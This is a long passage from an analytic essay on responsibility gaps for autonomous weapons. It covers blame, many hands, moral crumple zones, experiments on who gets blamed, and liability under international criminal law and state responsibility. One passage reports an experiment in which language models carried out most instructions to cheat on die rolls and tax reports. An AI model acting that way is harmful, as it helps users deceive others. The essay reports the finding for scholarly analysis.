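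Himmelreich's account makes the control condition too easy to meet. The outcome the commander controls is that the munition hits some target or none, so controlling it amounts to little more than controlling the launch. Meeting the condition therefore settles little, and the dispute moves to the knowledge condition. Himmelreich thinks she will usually meet that too, since anyone can foresee that weapons sometimes hit the wrong thing, and the standard of knowledge rises with the stakes. But foreseeing that mistakes are possible is different from knowing how likely they are. He also limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice. If her superiors ordered the launch, the question becomes whether they are responsible.

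Matthias's footnote suggests a reply. The driver's family wants to know why he died, and the commander can explain only why she accepted a risk that someone might. But an artillery officer whose shell goes astray can explain no more than that, and Sparrow holds the officer responsible. To excuse the commander, Sparrow would have to show that the munition's choice comes between her and the death in a way that a gust of wind blowing a shell off course does not.

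### How much error is tolerable

Simpson and Müller compare weapons with bridges. An engineer has to build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller divide the work for weapons in the same way. Governments set the standard, engineers build to it, and commanders stay within the conditions of use. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that follow. If everyone does their part, the weapon might still attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and no one would be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller therefore accept that there is a gap in blame, but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible.

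Investigators also cannot tell from one strike whether a weapon meets its standard. Simpson and Müller make this point with the malaria drug mefloquine. If the acceptable rate of hallucinations is one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient does not show that the rate is too high. Similarly, one destroyed truck does not show that a weapon falls short of its standard. The army would need reliable records of many strikes to judge that.

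Simpson and Müller permit the gap only if the weapon distributes risk fairly. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will probably die. One policy could cut the expected deaths to 11 but raise the risk fivefold for one million people, who could reasonably object that others were gaining at their expense. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. Expected deaths fall to ten, and although the remaining risk is shared unequally, nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could work like this second policy. The attacking army's soldiers would leave the battlefield, and civilians on the other side would face less danger than from human troops. They require both this reduction and that the risk to civilians be as low as technology allows.

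The comparison with human troops assumes that the army would have attacked anyway. If the munition lets the army attack districts where it would never have sent a crew, it increases the risk to civilians there instead of reducing it. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons could make going to war too easy.

A reasonable standard of care is also hard to define for a machine that behaves unpredictably. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this is the question in dispute, so an argument that takes such standards for granted comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Simpson and Müller expected in 2015 that, within about a decade, weapons would accurately distinguish armoured from soft-skinned vehicles by their heat and shape. Shaya's results on unfamiliar terrain show how a system could meet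 a sensible-looking standard on the test range but fail it on the road.

Sparrow could add that the army is now deciding in advance to kill some civilians for whose deaths nobody will be to blame, which was his original complaint about respect. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention. People no longer think artillery dishonourable, and they may get used to robots too. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow conceded that, unless the robot itself does the killing, the charge of disrespect rests on what are essentially conventions, but he still thought the charge strong enough to justify a ban.

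### Blaming the army, or a volunteer

Sparrow's list of candidates leaves out the army as a whole. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, note that philosophers often treat organisations as moral agents, because organisations can respond to moral reasons and reach decisions that no member directly supports. They recount David Copp's argument about a case in which an organisation does wrong but every member has a valid excuse or justification. Copp finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, and infers that the organisation is. In the truck case, the army accepted the munition's error rate, approved its threshold and trained the commander to trust it.

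Sparrow's view of punishment would rule out holding the army responsible, as well as the robot, since neither can suffer. That is probably too strict, because people condemn companies and states, and demand compensation from them, without supposing that they feel pain. Sparrow could better reply that Copp assumes the point in dispute, that somebody must be to blame. Blaming the institution may also let every official who shaped its decisions escape blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility in the chain of command instead, which raises the problem of how to divide it among many people.

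In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that someone could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. The person would gain the prestige of a high office in exchange for giving up some freedom, since they could not predict what they would have to answer for.

Consent makes the arrangement fairer if the officer could really refuse. But Sparrow could point out that agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy, any more than a false confession does. An officer who volunteers for punishment looks much like Enemark's predesignated scapegoat. The proposal works better for duties other than taking blame. A general can sensibly promise to investigate every strike, explain it to the families, pay compensation and withdraw the weapon if it keeps failing. People often take on such duties for harms they did not cause.

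### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human is to blame. If the strike on the truck was a pure accident, blame is not fitting, so there is no gap. If someone was careless earlier, that person is indirectly to blame, even if nobody could have stopped the munition by the time it dived.

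Himmelreich's definition is more favorable to Sparrow's argument. He says there is a gap when no one is responsible for what a machine does, but a human who did the same thing would have been. The bombing of the surrendering soldiers fits this definition. The truck case fits less clearly, because a careful gunner who honestly mistook the truck for a troop carrier might not deserve blame either. Himmelreich admits that his definition also covers harm by animals, and wonders why a gap should be a moral problem at all.

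Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give some reasons why it might be a problem if no one can fairly be blamed. If designers and operators can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Angry people may also look for a scapegoat. These are practical problems, and an army could reduce some of them without finding a culprit, for instance by compensating victims whether or not anyone was at fault.

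Some gaps in responsibility could even be welcome, because a machine would spare a gunner the lifelong guilt he may feel after killing a family by an honest mistake. But the victims would bear the loss while the attacking side got the relief. Such gaps could also make people less careful, as Robillard warns, because designers and commanders who see the machine's actions as separate from their own decisions have less reason to ask what they did wrong.

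### Four kinds of missing responsibility

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of at least four kinds of responsibility that can be absent.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise with the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, or has a valid excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | Neither the commander nor the engineers can say why the software accepted this truck |
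| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A contractor keeps the software secret, so the ministry cannot answer a parliamentary inquiry |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers leave civilian traffic to the commander, who assumes that they have dealt with it |

Someone can be culpable for a strike that nobody can explain, and a strike can be explained without anyone being culpable. If the commander was reckless, she is culpable even if nobody can explain the software's output. If the truck's load gave it the outline of a carrier, engineers may be able to explain the strike completely without finding anyone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that learning machines are not the only cause of these gaps. Large bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability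 long before such machines existed, and commercial secrecy can block an explanation that is technically possible.

This distinction raises a problem for Sparrow's appeal to respect. The relatives' right to know who was responsible, and why, is largely a right to accountability. An army could meet much of that obligation by giving a full and honest explanation, even if nobody was culpable. It could also convict an officer without the family ever learning why the munition attacked that truck.

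### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think philosophers should worry less about blame after the event and more about control before it. They distinguish causal control, the power to bring something about, from moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when an agent has causal control but falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate.

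The munition can destroy any vehicle in 100 square kilometres, but it cannot take into account that a driver is a civilian fleeing the fighting. The control gap therefore exists from launch, whether or not a truck comes along. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue for a duty to narrow such gaps until the risk is acceptable. They list four ways: making the machine a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, engineering it for safety, and using social controls. Only the first requires the machine to understand anything. In the truck case, the army could have confined the munition to an area with no civilian roads.

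*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) takes a similar approach, splitting the old concept into a gap in knowledge and a misalignment of control. This helps in practice because an army can look for a control gap before anyone dies. But keeping risk within "acceptable limits" does not eliminate it, and a civilian may still die through nobody's fault. Sparrow's question still applies to that death, even if it no longer seems the most urgent one.

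### The version that survives

A modest version of the argument is hard to deny. However careful everyone is, an army that uses enough of these munitions will eventually destroy civilian trucks and cause some deaths for which no individual deserves blame. This supports a ban only if a just means of war must always leave someone blameworthy, and it isn't enough for someone to answer for having accepted the risk. The same assumption would also make artillery unjust, but Sparrow accepts that an artillery officer is responsible because she accepted the risk.

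Sparrow's own argument for a ban requires a machine autonomous enough to excuse the commander, but not autonomous enough to be guilty itself. A munition that matches shapes against a profile does not meet that condition, though a future weapon might. Even then, someone would have known that they were arming an agent they could not control, and Sparrow would have to explain why that knowledge does not make them responsible when it does make Kony responsible.

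A more troubling version of the argument, based on ignorance, applies to weapons with learned classifiers. If nobody can estimate how often the software will mistake trucks for armour on unfamiliar ground, the commander cannot know what risk she is imposing. This may excuse her, particularly if her superiors gave her false confidence in the weapon. It does not excuse officials who knew that nobody had a good estimate and fielded the weapon anyway. The commander's excuse also weakens after the weapon first hits a truck by mistake, because commanders then have reason to expect it to happen again, provided that somebody finds out what the munition hit and tells them.

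## How responsibility spreads across many people

The commander's knowledge of the risk depended on people she had probably never met. Some had worked on the munition years before she launched it, and each made a decision that contributed to the strike on the truck.

### Six acceptable decisions

Suppose that the munition uses a learned classifier, and that this time a supervisor is watching its video feed with a working abort command. The history of the strike might look like this:

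| Who | What they did | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Marked vehicles in thousands of images. When a lorry under a tarpaulin was hard to identify, they followed their instructions and chose the closest military class | What the images were for |
| Developers | Set the threshold so that the munition would find 95% of armoured vehicles, as the contract required | That some labels were guesses |
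| Testers | Confirmed the error rates on a desert range and noted that nobody had tested the munition over farmland | Where the army would use it |
| Procurement officials | Checked the results against the written requirement, which did not mention farmland, and bought the munition | How much the terrain mattered |
| Commander | Read a one-page summary of the error rates and stayed within the approved limits | That the rates came from a desert |
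| Supervisor | Saw a blurred shape for six seconds, labelled as an armoured vehicle, and let the attack continue | That the software often confused covered lorries with armour |

All six people could show an inspector that they had done their jobs. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible.

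When many people contribute to a harm, the division of knowledge among them is a better excuse than their number. If six people knowingly push a car off a cliff, each is to blame, however little each one pushed. In this case, the labellers knew that covered lorries were ambiguous, the testers knew about the farmland, and the commander knew where the munition would fly. Anyone who had known all three would have had a strong reason not to launch.

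Devitt (2022) holds that poorly informed people are not blameworthy unless they kept themselves from being informed. By that rule, nearly everyone in the table is excused. But meeting one's own standard is a good defence only if the standard was good enough, and in this process a tester could fulfil a duty by writing a note and an official could fulfil another by filing it. The fault may therefore lie with whoever designed the process.

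Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents, "systemic" collateral damage that results from an army's rules, procedures and training, and harm that planners foresee and accept as militarily necessary. Crawford argues that armies often classify systemic harm as accidental. To the supervisor, the strike on the truck looks like an accident, but the same labels, tests and summary will produce more such strikes. Devitt adds a cause that arises early in development. If engineers spend most of their time training software to recognise military targets and little on protected objects, the software will be worse at recognising what it should spare.

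### The moral crumple zone

After such a strike, the nearest human may become what the anthropologist M. C. Elish called in 2019 a *moral crumple zone*, a person in a highly automated system who takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

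The supervisor in the table is an obvious candidate for blame. An inquiry could truthfully report that he had a video feed and an abort command but did not use the command. Devitt expects society to punish operators like him while those who build, deploy and maintain the systems largely escape punishment. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes the same process among senior leaders, who claim they lacked knowledge or control, so that accountability concentrates below them.

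Elish's idea of the crumple zone applies only when the blamed operator had little real control, so an inquiry first has to establish how much control the operator had. If he had a clear picture for two minutes but was looking at his phone, the blame would be fair.

### Whom the public blames

Experiments give limited support to the idea that people blame the nearest human. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments in which a representative sample of Americans judged a mistake that killed civilians. The more autonomous the drone was, the less they blamed its operator.

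Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, a general sends the aircraft to attack a metal factory. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in each country. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany.

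The average for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, so participants seem to have moved some responsibility up to the general without reducing the total. But they also left much of it with a machine, which cannot apologise, pay compensation or reform. The story included no developer, tester or supervisor to blame, and it described a deliberate crime, so we can infer little from it about how participants would judge the truck.

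Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the other was a human or a machine. An army might therefore protect its officers by stressing how independently a weapon acted. Kneer and Christen regard this kind of deliberate misdirection as a serious threat.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) studied delegation with real money at stake. Participants chose whether a third person's pay would depend on their own performance on a logic task or on a substitute's. The substitute was either another participant or an algorithm set to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. According to Kneer and Christen, this line of research found that people who delegate escape punishment more easily when they delegate to a machine. That conflicts with their own experiment, in which participants judged the general more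 harshly. The results may differ because one group judged failures at a logic task and the other judged a war crime.

A human who intervenes may also attract blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which a drone pilot could launch a strike that endangered a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. A supervisor who expects that reaction has a reason not to cancel a strike.

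Making software explain its decisions may not direct blame to the right people either. In experiments on civilian AI, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that explainability alone did not increase how much people blamed the system, its developer or its user.

All these participants reacted to stories or small games. A military board of inquiry has its own rules, and its members may have careers to protect, so Elish could still be right about institutions even if the public is more forgiving of operators than she feared.

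### What an overseer feels

A supervisor who does not feel responsible has less reason to watch carefully. Faas and colleagues tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software narrows their choices. They recruited 274 people online, and each oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. Near the end of each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of strong wind, a broken propeller or an obstacle. Six actions then appeared on screen, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. Depending on the group, software left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

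In each of the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and the software always left that action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with one available action decided faster and more accurately than people with two, four or six. Most of the gain in accuracy was guaranteed by the experiment's design, because their only button was always the right one. They also felt less responsible for the final crash than the other groups did, and felt that they had done less to cause it. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so two options were enough to keep the sense of responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all four groups, so the one-action group's lower sense of responsibility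 was not matched by a higher rating for the developer.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. But participants with two or more actions felt responsible for the last crash, which nobody could have prevented. This suggests that the feeling depended on the appearance of choice. The researchers warn against pseudo-choices. If an army added a useless second button, a supervisor might feel responsible without being any more able to prevent harm. He might then serve as a crumple zone more readily, because he would blame himself.

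The main result has another possible explanation. People with one action had seen it work nine times in a row, whereas many of the others had already crashed the drone through their own choices. The first group may have felt less responsible partly because a system that had never failed suddenly did.

The participants were also laypeople doing a civilian task with nothing at stake, and the experiment measured whether they felt responsible, which does not settle whether they were. Their choice differed from a weapon supervisor's because rejecting every action, which they did in fewer than 2% of decisions, could not save the drone. With the truck, aborting prevents the harm, so a supervisor with a single abort button has a real choice if he has the time and information to use it. The experiment is closer to the position of a missile-defence crew, who let the missile through if they do nothing.

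*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that people with only one available action also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those with a choice. These differences grew over the ten rounds, though ten videos are too few to show the effects of months of shifts. Among people with a choice, those who felt more autonomous decided more accurately, but participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous.

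### Asking for a result without naming the means

People who give a machine its instructions can also distance themselves from what it does. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported, so a reported six earned six cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of training examples, or turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The last column of the table is only an analogy, since the experiment did not involve weapons.

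| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest | Nearest military equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | A gunner choosing a target |
| By writing rules | about 75% | Engineers writing a target profile by hand |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% | Developers training a classifier |
| By setting a goal on a dial | about 15% | A commander asking for as many targets as possible |

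In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how openly a person has to ask for the lie. Someone writing rules must spell out that a rolled two should be reported as a six, while someone turning the dial only has to ask for profit and the machine works out how to cheat.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers people asked the machine to report, so the scoring does not explain the whole pattern.

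The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat on die rolls about as often as they asked other people. In a version about paying tax, they wanted machines to declare slightly less income than human agents (82.9% on average, compared with 85.0%).

The bigger difference was in obedience. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, all now superseded, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. A munition's classifier isn't a language model, and it has no way to refuse. Someone in a gun crew may object to an order to treat everything on a road as hostile, but a munition can't object when an officer gets the same effect by loosening its classifier's threshold.

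These results carry over to weapons only in part. The participants wanted a few extra cents and knew that cheating would get them. Our commander wanted to destroy armoured vehicles, gained nothing from hitting a truck, and could face an investigation. The experiments make it plausible that an officer under pressure for results, who would never sign an order to attack probable civilians, might choose a setting that has the same effect. They do not show that officers would accept civilian deaths more readily if they could ask for them vaguely. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than a quiet word to a subordinate.

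### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to show mathematically that some mixed groups of people and machines make individual accountability impossible. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, one for each member of the group, and set four conditions, or axioms:

1. Attributability. A member has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
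2. Foreseeability. A member's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome, given what it did and knew.
3. Non-vacuity. At least one member's share reaches some minimum size.
4. Completeness. The shares add up to 1.

The difficulty arises in a feedback loop where people and machines respond to each other. Each machine gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score multiplies how often the machine acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If *a* is the lowest score in the loop, the paper argues that no member can predict the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. For a loop of *n* members, the shares can then total at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness fails if that is less than 1, which happens when

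*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

This threshold, called the "accountability horizon", is about 0.67 for a loop of three. If *a* is 0.7, the shares total at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. According to the theorem, audits and oversight boards cannot fix this unless they also reduce the machines' autonomy.

A commander who launches a munition she cannot contact does not meet the theorem's conditions, because influence runs only one way. The theorem then allows individual accountability however autonomous the munition is. A supervisor with a video feed and an abort command arguably forms a loop of two with the munition, for which the threshold is 0.5. The munition would cross that threshold only by acting, more than half the time, in ways the supervisor would not approve, and few armies would keep such a weapon. More plausible cases of crossing the threshold are a swarm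 whose drones and operators keep adjusting to each other, or targeting software that learns from officers' approvals while the officers adapt to its rankings. Nobody has measured these scores in a real unit. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which checks only that the model behaves as its equations predict.

The foreseeability axiom is also hard to accept. If a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at someone, he can predict a death with a probability of one in six. The axiom caps his responsibility for the death at one sixth and assigns the rest to nobody, even though no machine is involved. Most people would say that he is fully responsible because he knowingly took the risk. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases by assuming that the contributors' predictions add up to at least 1.

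The inference from autonomy to unpredictability also looks unsound, because people can often predict a common outcome without knowing what a machine "believes". In the earlier example with 4 targets among 1,000 objects, the commander could have calculated the 72% probability of a wrong attack from the traffic and the error rates alone.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their impossibility result no longer holds if a group as a whole can bear responsibility. Their theorem is therefore at most an argument against requiring individual shares to account for all the responsibility, and armies have never relied on individual shares alone.

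### Responsibility by role

Filler offers the traditional military answer to the problem of many hands. Under US Navy regulations, a captain remains responsible for her ship even when she delegates the steering to others. If the ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep, the navy can remove her from command. Filler applies the same reasoning to a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon to attack certain kinds of target within set limits. Filler blames any gap in accountability on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions.

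This is a good reply to the claim that dividing the work must remove responsibility. An artillery strike also depends on observers, gunners, planners and shell-makers, none of whom does the whole job. A role also helps when knowledge is divided, because it can give one person the duty to collect what the others know. The captain did not see the other ship, but it was her job to train a crew that would see it and wake her.

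Giving someone a role does not make it fair to blame them. Devitt cites a declaration on responsible AI that distinguishes role responsibility (whose duty something was) from moral responsibility. After a collision, removing a ship's captain from command can be justified as a way to keep standards high even if she personally did little wrong, but imprisoning her would need a stronger reason.

The captain also has powers that our commander lacks. She can drill her crew and replace a careless officer, but the commander cannot retrain the classifier or order tests over farmland. Filler himself holds that nobody may ethically use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they use it, and that the chain of command that authorises such use is culpable. On that view, the officials who filed the testers' note in this version of the strike are more to blame than the supervisor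 who had six seconds.

Those officials may have changed jobs long before the munition hit anything. Responsibility by role can work only if the army decides, before fielding the weapon, who must check by virtue of their post that the tests match the terrain where the weapon will be used, and gives whoever holds that post the power to refuse its use.

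## What criminal law and state liability can reach

An army can remove an officer from her post without proving that she committed a crime. A court that wants to imprison her, or to make someone pay the truck driver's family, has to fit the strike into an existing legal category. The outcome depends heavily on the facts, so the rest of this section uses three versions of the strike:

- **Deliberate misuse.** The commander knows that only fleeing families are using the roads. She wants to hit them, and she knows that their lorries look enough like troop carriers for the munition to attack.
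- **A known error rate.** She wants to destroy armour, but she has read a test report showing that 30% of the munition's attacks in such conditions hit civilian vehicles.
- **An unforeseeable malfunction.** Long and careful trials gave no sign of trouble, but a flaw in one sensor chip, which no reasonable inspection would have caught, makes the truck register as a tank.

### Intent and knowledge

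Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Deliberate misuse meets this test. The commander used the munition to attack civilians, as she might have used a rifle, and its autonomy does not excuse her. A prosecutor could still struggle to prove the misuse was deliberate, because the order on file mentions only armoured vehicles. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that an autonomous weapon might help its user hide what she intended or knew.

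The commander who knows the error rate does not want to hit civilian vehicles. She would still have the required intent if she were practically certain of hitting one, but a 30% risk per launch is far from certainty. If she launches 20 munitions and the errors are independent, however, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%, so she can be almost sure that the campaign will hit one even though any single launch probably won't.

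It is unclear whether judges would add the launches together. The obvious charge is directing attacks against civilians, and she could answer that she directed each one at armour. The statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. But that test weighs the harm against the military advantage, and judges might find that 14 destroyed troop carriers outweigh six trucks.

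The malfunction involves neither intent nor knowledge, so it is not a crime under the Rome Statute. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have also not joined the ICC, so it can try their soldiers mainly for crimes committed on the territory of a member state.

### The dispute over recklessness

The commander who launches despite the 30% figure is reckless, which means knowingly taking a risk without good reason. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, applies to attacks committed "wilfully". SIPRI reports that this word covers recklessness but not negligence, according to the Red Cross commentary and several international judgments. The Rome Statute does not mention recklessness, and most scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes it. The same commander could therefore be convicted in a national court that follows the protocol but acquitted by the ICC.

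Lawyers also disagree about whether *dolus eventualis* is enough for a conviction at the ICC. In this concept from continental European law, a person foresees a harmful result as a real possibility and accepts it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats the question as settled because ICC judges excluded this mental state in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. SIPRI considers it open. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and the statute's list of war crimes uses the word "intentionally", which judges might read more broadly. SIPRI's caution seems right, since ICC judges do not have to follow earlier judgments.

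Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines attacks in which people and machines share the targeting. According to the Asser Institute's summary, Bo finds that even the lower standard of *dolus eventualis*, which requires a person to foresee and accept a risk, would often not be met, because automation changes what people can perceive. For example, a commander who has read only a one-page summary of desert tests cannot accept the risk to covered lorries if she never thought of it.

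The commander in the 30% case uses a weapon that too often fails to tell civilians from soldiers, which is closer to an indiscriminate attack than to an attack aimed at civilians. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that neither treaty defines a separate war crime for attacks that are indiscriminate in this sense. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICC have dealt with this by treating such attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo finds this a poor fit because failing to aim properly is different from aiming at civilians. States also haven't agreed how many errors make a weapon indiscriminate. SIPRI asks whether a 5% failure rate would be enough, and leaves the question to be settled case by case.

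### The supervisor who does nothing

An operator might be watching the video feed and have a working abort command. In Bo's example, an operator fails to stop a weapon programmed to attack tanks, and it hits a bus full of civilians. The treaties describe the relevant crimes as acts, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, and the operator did neither.

Most national legal systems treat a failure to act like an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute has no general clause on failures to act. Its drafters discussed one but dropped it, and scholars disagree about what that implies.

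The supervisor probably has a duty to intervene, because the law of war requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But he must also have been able to act on that duty. If he had six seconds of blurred video labelled as an armoured vehicle, it was not apparent that the target was not military. A supervisor who recognised the truck and let the munition dive anyway would be much easier to convict.

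Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects prosecutors to rely more on failures to act, because people's role in attacks is shifting towards supervision. Liability for failing to act is one of the less settled parts of the law.

### Why command responsibility does not fit

Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies command responsibility to military commanders who knew, or should have known, about crimes by forces under their effective control. The appeal of treating an autonomous munition as one of the commander's soldiers is that "should have known" is an easier standard to meet than intent.

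Holding a superior criminally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does is difficult because there may be no underlying crime, as the law blog Rethinking SLIC notes. The superior also cannot discipline a weapon or hand it over to a prosecutor.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that the doctrine of command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was built for human hierarchies, but also recommends it as a key way to hold commanders liable for using weapons with serious, foreseeable defects. That liability could work as a new offence modelled on Article 28 of the Rome Statute, but it is not what Article 28 currently provides.

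Such an offence would still need a standard of knowledge. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cyber weapons, discusses the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judgment in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general. The judges rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility and required information that had put the superior on notice of offences. They held that knowing of just any risk, however low, was not enough. Article 28 is deliberately broader for military commanders. Under either test, a report of 30% errors would surely put a commander on notice, but the malfunction would not.

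Command responsibility remains useful when a person commits the crime. A general who learns that our commander is sending munitions after refugees, and does nothing, can be liable for the commander's crime. But if the commander was only reckless, and the ICC does not treat recklessness as enough, she has committed no crime for which the general could be liable.

### Carelessness and precautions

A commander can breach the law of war without bad intentions. Besides the duty to verify targets, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires planners to take all feasible precautions to choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians. The commander who knew about the 30% rate may have breached this duty if she could have waited until the roads were empty, or used a weapon that lets a person confirm each target.

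SIPRI notes, however, that neither treaty makes a failure to take precautions a war crime in itself. A prosecutor can offer such a failure as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians, but carelessness is weak evidence of that intent.

What counts as feasible is also unsettled. Some experts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available to her. That test doesn't specify how much she needs to understand about the software, and the law of war doesn't explicitly require technical knowledge. Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty begins with the attack or already covers the programming. If it covers the programming, it could apply to an officer who approved the target profile years earlier.

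Military law can punish carelessness. American courts-martial define simple negligence as failing to take the care a reasonably careful person would have taken in similar circumstances. Dereliction of duty, a separate offence, covers service members who neglect duties they knew or should have known they had. Neither requires proof that anyone wanted to hurt a civilian. A commander who ignored the 30% figure could be convicted, as could a uniformed tester who failed to pass on a warning.

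These offences have their own weaknesses. Officers in the accused's own chain of command usually decide whether to prosecute dereliction, and civilian engineers are mostly outside military law. The standard of care also follows normal practice, so if every commander launches based on a one-page summary, it is hard to call one of them careless. The driver's family may also feel that a conviction for neglecting a duty does not reflect the fact that he was killed.

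### The state that launched it

State responsibility does not require a guilty individual. Under rules drawn up by the UN's International Law Commission, as SIPRI summarises them, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach, promise not to repeat it if circumstances require, and make full reparation. Fault and damage matter only if the obligation requires them.

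Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that the rules for attributing conduct to a state cover only what people do, and that an operator with no real influence over an attack may have done nothing that can be attributed. But she finds the necessary human conduct in higher-level decisions to deploy the weapon and set its limits, and concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility.

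Malik and colleagues reach the same conclusion more directly. An army is an organ of the state, so under Article 4 of the Commission's rules its conduct counts as the state's. The demanding "effective control" test comes from Article 8, which covers private groups. The Lieber Institute's article describes a machine's unpredictable actions as difficult to attribute to a state, but it doesn't discuss Article 4, and the army did choose to launch the munition.

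Whether the state broke a rule is a harder question. It plainly did in the deliberate case. In the 30% case, it probably failed to take precautions and may have carried out an indiscriminate attack. States disagree about the malfunction case. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure "is not a violation" of the law of war as such, while Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions.

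Part of this disagreement comes from the wording of the rules. Civilians must not be "the object of attack", which some lawyers read as covering only deliberate attacks. The proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, not the harm that results. On these readings, a state can destroy the truck without breaching either rule.

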